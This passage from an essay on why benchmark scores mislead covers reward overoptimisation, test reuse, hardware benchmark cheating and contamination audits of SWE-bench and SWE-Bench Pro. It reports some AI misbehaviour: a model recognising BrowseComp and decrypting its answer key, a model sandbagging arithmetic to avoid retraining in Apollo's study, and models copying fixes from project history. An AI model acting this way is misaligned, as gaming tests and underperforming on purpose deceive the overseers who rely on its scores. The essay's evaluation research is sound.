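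The imitation's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, to take invented values, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

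The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger imitations had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined less. More comparison data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the imitations did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

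Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model trained on ordinary answers might learn that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Their gold reward was itself a model, so they could not detect where its judgments differed from those of real people. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. The analogy with benchmarks is also loose, because developers may consult a benchmark between versions of a model without training directly on its score. We therefore cannot use these curves to determine how much developers can tune a model to a benchmark before the score stops measuring capability.

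*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar behaviour in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the reference. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the peak.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

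√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information about preferences to draw on. They tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest imitation, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%.

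### Using the same test many times

A developer can also fit a model to a test whose answers stay hidden. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists three ways test information reaches a model: items from a shared source appear in both the training and test data, the training data contains near-duplicates of test items, or the model is scored repeatedly on the same test. Repeated scoring lets the developer learn about the answers from the scores alone.

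An entrant who knows nothing about a subject can still score above 50% on a test of 500 yes-or-no questions by trying many sets of random answers and using their scores. Each set scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the best of 100 sets will score about 56%. The entrant can do better by reversing all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, so that each set is right slightly more often than wrong, and then taking a majority vote of the 100 sets on each question. That vote will score about 64%. On 500 new questions, both methods would score 50% on average.

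The worst-case bounds for the two strategies differ in the same way. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) give them for k submissions and n test items in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The largest error in the scores grows as √(log k ÷ n) if the entrant fixes all the submissions in advance, but it can grow as √(k ÷ n) if each submission can depend on earlier scores. Going from 100 to 400 submissions raises the first bound by 14% and doubles the second.

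Organisers can limit the leak by revealing less. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes publishing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Entrants then cannot learn from small changes in their scores, and the error in the best published score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Developers rarely do anything like the majority vote, and the damage in practice has been much milder than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a competition platform that ranks final entries on data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

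Several things probably limit the harm from reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts Blum and Hardt's argument that analysts learn less from a test if they only check whether a model beat the previous best and ignore the failures. The paper's own explanation is that similar models make many of the same mistakes, so scoring one more of them reveals little. The number of possible answers matters too. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. Even with a good model to start from and 5,000 queries, their best attack gained only about 3%.

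Some of this protection is weaker for language-model benchmarks. Other things being equal, the worst-case error on a 500-task test is ten times that on 50,000 images, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. These bounds also assume that developers see only an overall score. If the answers are public, a model can learn them directly and the number of submissions hardly matters.

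### Training on the test task

Models can also score higher by practising the kind of task a test contains, without seeing any of its questions or answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this effect in 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge). Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing.

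The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. In a separate check, the researchers gave this kind of training only to some of the older models. Those models then led the versions without it by 9 and 22 points, similar to the newer models' original lead, and the leads disappeared when all the models received further training.

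Leaked answers could explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. To test this, the researchers used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Normally, these take a model's answer to be the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark in this format. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than memorised the answers.

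Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this kind of training as malpractice, and it benefits a school that wants a model for maths exercises. But it can mislead a buyer who takes the 19 points as better reasoning in general, or who compares two models that have had different amounts of practice. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems likens that comparison to choosing between a weaker student who prepared well for an exam and a better one who did not. Campbell noted the same problem in the 1970s, when teaching the answers in Texarkana was a scandal but people were still debating whether tutors could use similar items from other tests.

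The equal-training results show that a fairly small amount of practice was enough to produce the newer models' whole lead. Those models' gains may still have been real, since the extra training may have given the older models a real skill. The evidence covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from around 2023, so the size of the effect may be quite different for 2026 models.

### Predictions to check

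These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the test changes.

| Source of the gain | New items in the same format | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers, or answers inferred from repeated scoring | Disappears | Disappears |
| Practice with the format | Remains | Shrinks, unless the format is similar |
| Greater ability | Remains | Remains |

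A lower score on fresh items is not enough to show memorisation, because the new items may be harder. Harder items should lower every system's score, whereas a drop caused by memorisation should appear mainly in systems that saw the old items. Fresh items also cannot detect practice with the format, so a model can score as well on them as on the old items and still do worse on other work than its score suggests.

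Evaluators need a second test of the same ability, one that developers have had less reason to target, to find gains confined to the first. Goodhart similarly compared the measures of money chosen as targets with the other measures. If developers have practised for both tests, the two scores may rise together.

Weak agreement between tests on the top systems is the hardest sign to interpret. In the model, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.26 when systems become more alike in ability, even if nobody has tuned anything. A fall in correlation would be better evidence of tuning if the systems' abilities were as widely spread as before. If the standard deviation of ability stays at 10 while the standard deviation of the advantage on each test rises from 5 to 10, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

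## Experiments that change the test and keep the task

A tester who suspects that a system has learned the test can change something that should not affect the result and run the test again. The tester might change only a file name, or write new questions to the old specification. If the score holds, the system probably did not depend on the old version. If the score falls, the tester has to work out why. This is usually easy for graphics cards and phones, because the work stays exactly the same, but it is seldom easy for language models.

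### Renamed programs on graphics cards and phones

Games control a graphics card through a driver, software that the card's maker writes and can tune to a single game, much as compiler engineers tuned their products to eqntott. In October 2001 the review site HardOCP altered the shooting game Quake III Arena, then a popular benchmark, so that it ran under another name. The driver for ATI's Radeon 8500 card no longer recognised the game, which then looked better but ran more slowly. A reader's summary on Slashdot (2001) put the slowdown at about 15%. According to The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001), the driver had probably compressed the game's textures, the images that cover surfaces, so that they moved through memory faster.

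The Register defended ATI, arguing that players often make the same trade in the game's own settings and that the difference was hard to see without enlarging a screenshot to 400%. Quake III players did get the extra speed, but the frame rate was misleading for anyone who used it to predict speed in other games or to compare the card with one that drew sharper images. Within weeks ATI released a new driver. Lal Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found its image quality identical to that of Nvidia's GeForce3 and its speed within 4%, and ATI said its tuning now worked in every game built on the same engine. Renaming the game had correctly shown that the driver depended on the name, but the test may have understated what the card could do with a better driver.

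The dispute over 3DMark03, a benchmark made up of game-like scenes, is better documented. Its maker, Futuremark, audited Nvidia's drivers in May 2003 after testers noticed oddities in the images. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) lists eight ways the drivers recognised parts of the benchmark. In one scene, the driver left out the sky just beyond the view of the benchmark's fixed camera, so anyone who moved the camera saw the sky cut off. The driver also replaced the code that draws water with a version that needed less computation, which on some systems more than doubled the frame rate early in the scene.

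Futuremark then made trivial changes to the code, such as swapping two registers, that left the work and the picture the same. The score of an Nvidia GeForceFX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1% because it divided by the new score instead of the old one. An ATI card, which served as a control, lost only 1.9%, within the 3% margin of error. If the changes had made the benchmark harder, the ATI card should have slowed down as well. Almost all of its small loss came from one scene, however, which suggested that ATI's driver recognised that scene too.

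The Register reported that in June Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" and called Nvidia's design an application-specific optimisation. Nvidia's next driver raised the score on the altered benchmark from 4,729 to 5,715. Weinand, in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23*, attributed the gain to the return of the optimisations that Futuremark had disabled. In November Futuremark (2003) altered the program again and stopped counting scores from drivers it had not approved. Renaming or altering a test therefore works only until the manufacturer learns to recognise the new version.

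Phone makers used a simpler method. *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Lal Shimpi and Klug, 2013) listed 13 phones and tablets. Eight of them recognised at least one benchmark app and immediately ran the processor at its highest speed with every core switched on. In one mode, a graphics test on Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 ran 3% faster under its public name than under a private one. In another mode it ran 10% faster, and larger gains were found later.

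| Reported | Devices | How much higher the recognised test scored | Testers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Nvidia GeForceFX 5900 Ultra | 24% | Altered the benchmark, then approved drivers |
| 2013 | Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | 3% to 10% | Renamed their copies of the apps |
| 2014 | Ten Samsung and Sony devices | up to 20% | Left affected results out of the chart |
| 2018 | Huawei and Honor phones | up to 47% | Removed the phones from the rankings |
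| 2026 | REDMAGIC 11 Pro and Pro+ | up to 24% | Removed the phones from the rankings |

The 2014 figure comes from *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (Poole, 2014). Poole's company, which makes the Geekbench 3 app, added a detector that reported whether a phone was boosting its speed. Samsung removed the boost in its next Android update. UL (2018), the testing company that by then published 3DMark, compared the public app with a private copy that manufacturers could not obtain. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) describes the same comparison on the REDMAGIC phones.

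These phones did run faster during the test, and their owners could sometimes have had the same speed outside it. REDMAGIC's maker told Android Authority that its benchmarks reflected what the hardware could do with its cooling and performance features fully on. UL Solutions objected that the phone switched to this mode automatically when it detected 3DMark. It also measured surface temperatures above 50°C. Huawei promised to let users turn on its performance mode themselves. The higher score is the right one for an owner who turns the mode on and accepts the heat.

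### Fresh questions for old AI tests

Renaming a benchmark app doesn't change the work a phone has to do. But a language model reads the whole task, so rewording it or writing new questions may make it harder. If the score then drops, developers may have fitted the model to the old test, the new questions may be harder, or the model may be fragile, meaning that it fails when a problem it can solve is worded differently. Fragility is a reason to doubt the old score, because users phrase things in their own way, but harder questions are not. However, a model can be fragile even if nobody tuned it to a test, and keeping the test secret would not fix that.

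The best-known early experiment tested image-recognition models on a new version of the ImageNet benchmark. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a one-point lead on the old photographs became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new ones. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, whereas one would expect them to have lost the most if repeated use of the old test set had inflated the scores.

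That left difficulty as the most likely explanation, and the researchers had tried to control for it. They asked crowd workers whether each photograph showed the object named in its label, then chose new photographs with about the same rate of agreement as the old ones. The scores were very sensitive to this rate. On a second set, with higher agreement, models lost only about 3 points, and on a third, with the highest agreement, they gained about 2.

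*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only a few workers judged each photograph, so some photographs got a high rate of agreement by luck. The new photographs came from a pool with lower agreement on average, so those that seemed to match the old ones were really somewhat harder. This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but in the selection of test items instead of models. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, so most of the drop came from harder items, even though the study had tried carefully to match human difficulty.

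GSM1k, a 2024 remake of the maths benchmark GSM8K, produced a clearer sign of fitting. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new word problems, matched to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People who had not written the problems solved about as many new ones as old ones in a fixed time, and could hardly tell the two sets apart.

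Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, did consistently worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points in the paper's revised version. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. If the new problems were simply harder, every family should have lost points, so the uneven losses suggest a cause in how developers had trained particular models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to lose more, though this accounted for only about a third of the variation in losses. Even the models that lost the most could still solve many problems they could not have seen, so a large part of their score on the old test reflected real ability.

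GSM1k cannot detect the effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured, because practice on similar maths exercises would help just as much on its new problems.

### Disguised and dated coding tasks

It is harder to say what counts as the same task in coding tests. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified are well known, and a model can know one thoroughly without having seen the fix for a particular bug. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that familiarity by disguising the projects.

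The researchers made four changes. First, one language model rewrote each bug report and another checked that nothing essential was missing. Second, a translation layer renamed the project's files, functions and variables, so that an agent saw "LedgerSuite" where the project had "QuerySet", and restored the original names in the agent's commands before running them. The third change reordered the functions within a file, and the fourth rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For both the third and fourth changes, the researchers ran the project's tests to check that everything that had worked still worked and that the bug was still there.

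| Model | Original tasks solved | Bug report reworded | Project renamed | All four changes | Steps per task, original and fully changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |

The score of a fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points. This drop is not comparable with the others because it comes from 300 tasks that Chen and colleagues picked for showing the strongest signs of leakage.

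Rewording the bug report made almost no difference, so a tester who changed only the wording would have found nothing wrong. Most of the loss came from the new names. For the two models whose steps the researchers broke down, more than four fifths of the extra steps were for navigating the project. On one bug in Django, a framework for building websites, an agent took 37 steps in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same repair both times.

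New names might also make the work harder for anyone. "Ledger" is a poor name for code that queries a database, and would probably slow down an engineer new to the project too. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the changes. The changes increased the number of steps it needed by only 8%, compared with 76% on the old tasks.

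This control is sensible but small. A rate of 17.27% is 19 tasks out of 110. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on the old tasks, and losing the same share here would have meant four or five fewer successes, a drop that could be masked by chance. The difference in steps is probably better evidence, although the newer tasks also came from different projects. The researchers tried only one model on them.

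The same figures show why comparing tasks by date alone can mislead. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.3% on the new, a gap of almost 30 points. Disguising the old tasks removed about 11 of those points. The rest, which is most of the gap, may come from harder bugs in the new tasks or from memory that survived the disguise, so these figures don't support attributing it all to contamination.

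How much the 11 points matter depends on whose code the model will work on. A model's familiarity with Django is useful to a company that builds its website with Django, just as a faster matrix300 was useful to a laboratory that multiplied large matrices. A company with its own private code should expect performance closer to the disguised score. It should also expect a larger bill, because GPT-5.4-mini processed about three and a half times as much text per task after the changes.

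Other experiments withhold the project and test recall. Chen and colleagues showed each model a task's identifier and a little of the bug report, then revealed more in stages. Experts judged whether the answers contained specific details that the model had not yet been shown. They found such details for more than 65% of the tasks with every model, and the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%. OpenAI has also run probes on the same benchmark.

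Some apparent recall is good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on files outside it. An experienced programmer can often guess where a bug is from its description, so 53% is the baseline for guessing, and the difference of about 23 points is the evidence of memory. That difference is rough because both figures are maxima.

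*BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks it identifies as contaminated and leaves the rest unchanged. The scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified then fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, which would take a score of 80% to about 71%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, they fell by up to 55.9%. When entries ran the same model in different software, their drops differed by at most 3.3%, so the effect seems to come from the model.

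The relative losses were larger on harder tasks, over 20% on those that take a person one to four hours and under 10% on those that take less than an hour. *BenchChecker* attributes this to models relying more on memory as bugs get harder. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. Suppose a model solves 180 of 200 easy tasks and 10 of 40 hard ones, and a checker removes 30% of the solved tasks in each group but none of the unsolved ones. The easy score falls from 90% to 86%, a relative loss of 4%. The hard score falls from 25% to 19%, a relative loss of 24%, although the checker flagged the same share of successes. The actual losses also depend on how many unsolved tasks the checker removed.

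Two other benchmarks made from public code found little sign of copying. *DDBench* (2026), which tests debugging on distributed systems, compared 204 successful repairs with the original fixes. Of these, 44 shared no line with the original, and most of the rest overlapped only partially. *SWE Atlas* (2026) applied a similar check to refactoring and test-writing tasks whose instructions experts had rewritten, and found far less similarity than memorised solutions would produce. Comparing patches can reveal a memorised fix, but not whether a model has memorised which file to open. Disguising the projects seems to have removed this second kind of help.

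Developers have begun to act on such evidence. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for problems that its Opus 4.7 model appeared to have memorised, and left those problems out of its headline scores.

### Small changes and repeated attempts

Fragility is clearest on problems too easy for difficulty to explain the failures. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) took well-known school problems in Chinese and subtly changed a condition so that the familiar solution no longer applied. The leading models of early 2025 lost more than 50% of their performance in some cases. Extra instructions and worked examples did not fix this.

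Many of these models probably answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one they were given. A more charitable reading is that some treated the odd condition as a typo and answered the question the person seemed to have meant. People do this too, and the paper acknowledges that a remedy should not make models too harsh on typos. Either way, the user gets a wrong answer to the question as written. New problems of the usual kind would not have revealed this weakness, because the familiar method would have worked on them.

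Evaluators who test several versions of a question also have to allow for random errors. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and evaluators then pass a question only if the model also gets four reworded versions right. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, the score falls to about 86%, even though the rewording made no question harder.

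Evaluators can find out whether the wording matters by also asking the original question five times. If that score is also about 86%, the rewording didn't lower the score. If it is 95%, the new versions probably caused most of the drop. Either way, the 86% matters to anyone who plans to run a model thousands of times without checking its work. A user who reads each answer and can ask again may reasonably care more about the 97%.

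### Models that recognise a test

Phone software can recognise a benchmark by its app's name, and a language model can sometimes recognise one from the questions themselves and act on this. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, describes how Anthropic's model did so on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. The model concluded that it was being tested, worked out which test it was taking, and decrypted the answer key to get the answers.

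Correcting for answers reached in unintended ways lowered the scores only slightly. In March 2026 Anthropic improved its software for detecting such answers and corrected the figures in its *System Card* (2026). For a single agent, it found three more and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found eleven more. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those eleven questions, and the agents got eight right by legitimate means, so the team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

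The second run is more informative because it shows which answers the agents could have found without the leak. Marking all eleven wrong would have understated the agents' ability. But the corrections cover only what the earlier detection software missed, so they do not measure the total effect of leaked answers on an unprotected test. Fresh questions would not protect the test if an agent could find the answers to those online too.

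Recognising a test can also lead to a lower score, which phone makers had no reason to seek. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) at the safety organisation Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test together with documents about the consequences of the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when the documents warned that a model too good at arithmetic would be trained to remove the skill.

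The difficulty of the arithmetic did not change, so neither memory nor harder questions can explain the 65-point difference. The researchers had planted the warning where the model would read it. Ordinary capability tests contain no such warning, so the result is a poor guide to how often models hold back in practice. But it does mean that a low score on a test with visible consequences is weaker evidence of inability than the same score on a test without them.

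## Audits of tasks and grading

A re-test can show that a score depends on something it shouldn't, but often doesn't reveal the cause. Auditors look for the cause by reading the tasks, the graders and the transcripts of models' attempts, and counting the flaws they find. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two properties that auditors can check in a test of AI agents. A test has task validity if agents with the ability of interest, and only those agents, can succeed at the task. It has outcome validity if the grader passes all successful work and nothing else. Auditors of coding tests have mostly found failures of outcome validity, where the grader fails good work or passes bad work.

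### How SWE-bench got its tasks

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, drew its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. It grades a model's patch (its proposed change to the code) with tests from the pull request that first fixed the bug. A pull request is the package of code and tests a developer submits for a project to accept. Reusing these tests provided many realistic tasks without the work of writing new tests. But developers write these tests to confirm one particular fix, and have no reason to allow for others that would work equally well.

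One task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers discussed it and decided to phase the setting out. The hidden test therefore passes only if the function issues a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on. A model that sees only the user's report has almost no chance of guessing those words.

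*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, most often because the tests might reject valid solutions. About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of those became SWE-bench Verified.

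GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The model was the same, so the gain did not reflect any improvement in its capability. OpenAI checked whether the score rose only because the screening had removed harder tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

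They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the repair that were missing from the description. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that nobody had asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject correct work. A user reported that pyreverse, the part of Pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagrams to show them. The developer who fixed this put some of the new code in a helper function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. The hidden test file begins by importing that function by name. If a model reads the type hints correctly but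 gives its helper another name, or writes no helper at all, the import fails before any diagrams are checked, and the model gets no credit.

One task with wide tests comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a single function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of those bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

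OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it had selected those tasks because a good model often failed them, so impossible tasks were bound to be common among them. The Decoder, a news site, applied the figure to the whole benchmark in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, reporting that at least 59.4% of its tasks were flawed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Their tests cannot have been impossible, since o3 passed them reliably, but some may have been so weak that they accepted wrong repairs, which an audit of failures alone would not reveal.

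If all 82 tasks had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, and 80.9% would have been close to that maximum. But OpenAI found that some models could pass tasks of this kind.

### Passing a test by remembering the fix

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only" that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 and decided to include it.

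On a 500-task test, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. Models may not have solved all 31 from memory, since OpenAI acknowledges that some might guess a name such as "get_annotation". *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes four tasks whose tests require an unstated choice, such as a fixed order for a list, yet nearly all the leading entries pass them.

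To check more widely whether models had memorized the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. GPT-5's questions might have given away the answer, so another judge checked the strongest cases for hints.

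All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Gemini reproduced the bug report and the corrected line of code when given little more than a task's identifier. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from inside a fix word for word. The models come from three competing companies, so ordinary training on public code is a more likely cause than deliberate cheating by one of them. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered, so the probe shows that contamination existed but not how many points it added to the models' scores.

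OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because, it said, gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. The evidence for this claim is strongest for small differences between top scores. It gives little reason to doubt that a model scoring 75% was much better at fixing bugs than GPT-4o, which scored 33%.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark released in September 2025 by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark as a substantially harder successor. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the original fixes average 107 lines across four files, and people wrote a list of requirements for each task and checked the tests. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and come from projects whose licences Scale hoped would keep the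 code out of training data. OpenAI's probe found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete fix from memory.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but some of that rise probably did not come from new models. GPT-5 scored the initial 23.3%, and Scale later listed it at 41.8% with a high reasoning setting. By then, Scale had run most models with no cost cap and up to 250 turns, whereas some earlier runs had stopped at 50. Changes in how testers ran the same model may therefore account for up to 18 of the 57 points.

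In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in a working copy of the project and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and as a group they judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the public tasks, so unlike the 59.4% they describe the whole test, except for any faults the filter missed.

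Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

Models sometimes pass broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Models may have guessed or remembered what those tests required, or the tests may have been too lenient.

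Models could also look up the answer. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied the solution from the project's history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group guards against this on the older benchmark by cutting off network access and deleting all project history later than the bug report.

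OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months and named no replacement. Scale responded in October by publishing a repaired version with the AI company Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) do not dispute that the original had many faults. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. When they rewrote an instruction to settle a flagged fault, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. They accepted the rewrite only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

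Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). This is good evidence that the repaired tasks are solvable, but weaker evidence of how Opus 5 compares with other models, because the auditors looked for faults using failed attempts by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They were therefore more likely to repair a task that one of those two models had failed. The top scores on the full test are close to the maximum, although scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks still range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

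The audits of these 731 tasks give very different totals because each counted something different.

| Audit | What it counted | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and researcher | Judged broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Judged broken | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two AI judges agree that the tests demand unstated details | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, automated stage | Flagged for revision | 387 | 53% |
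| Dan and colleagues, whole project | Repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The 66% is not the share of tasks with wrong grades. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, and many of those changes just made the grader run the few tests it needed instead of the project's entire test suite. This prevents crashes and timeouts, but the graders for most of these tasks may already have graded most patches correctly.

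### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

Dan and colleagues sorted the 480 tasks by their main fault, which makes it possible to count how many pushed in each direction.

| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Lower | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lower | 15 |
| The grading program or its setup is defective | Lower | 247 |
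| Instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | Higher | 22 |
| Tests leave part of the work unchecked | Higher | 34 |
| Miscellaneous | Unclear | 21 |

Faults that lower scores outnumber the others by 403 to 56, but that doesn't mean the old scores were too low. A narrow test can lower a model's score only on the task it belongs to, whereas a model that finds the fixes online can use them on many tasks. Before Dan and colleagues cut off the network, one frontier model copied the original solution word for word on 351 tasks it passed. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those tasks, so copying had hidden a real ability to do them. The other 114 are worth almost 16 points on a 731-task benchmark.

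Grading errors in both directions also squeeze scores together. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and ran ten model configurations three times on each. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem. As VentureBeat reported, the benchmark's graders had rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. For a model that truly solves a share p of the tasks, those rates give

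expected score = 0.76p + 0.085(1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.675p

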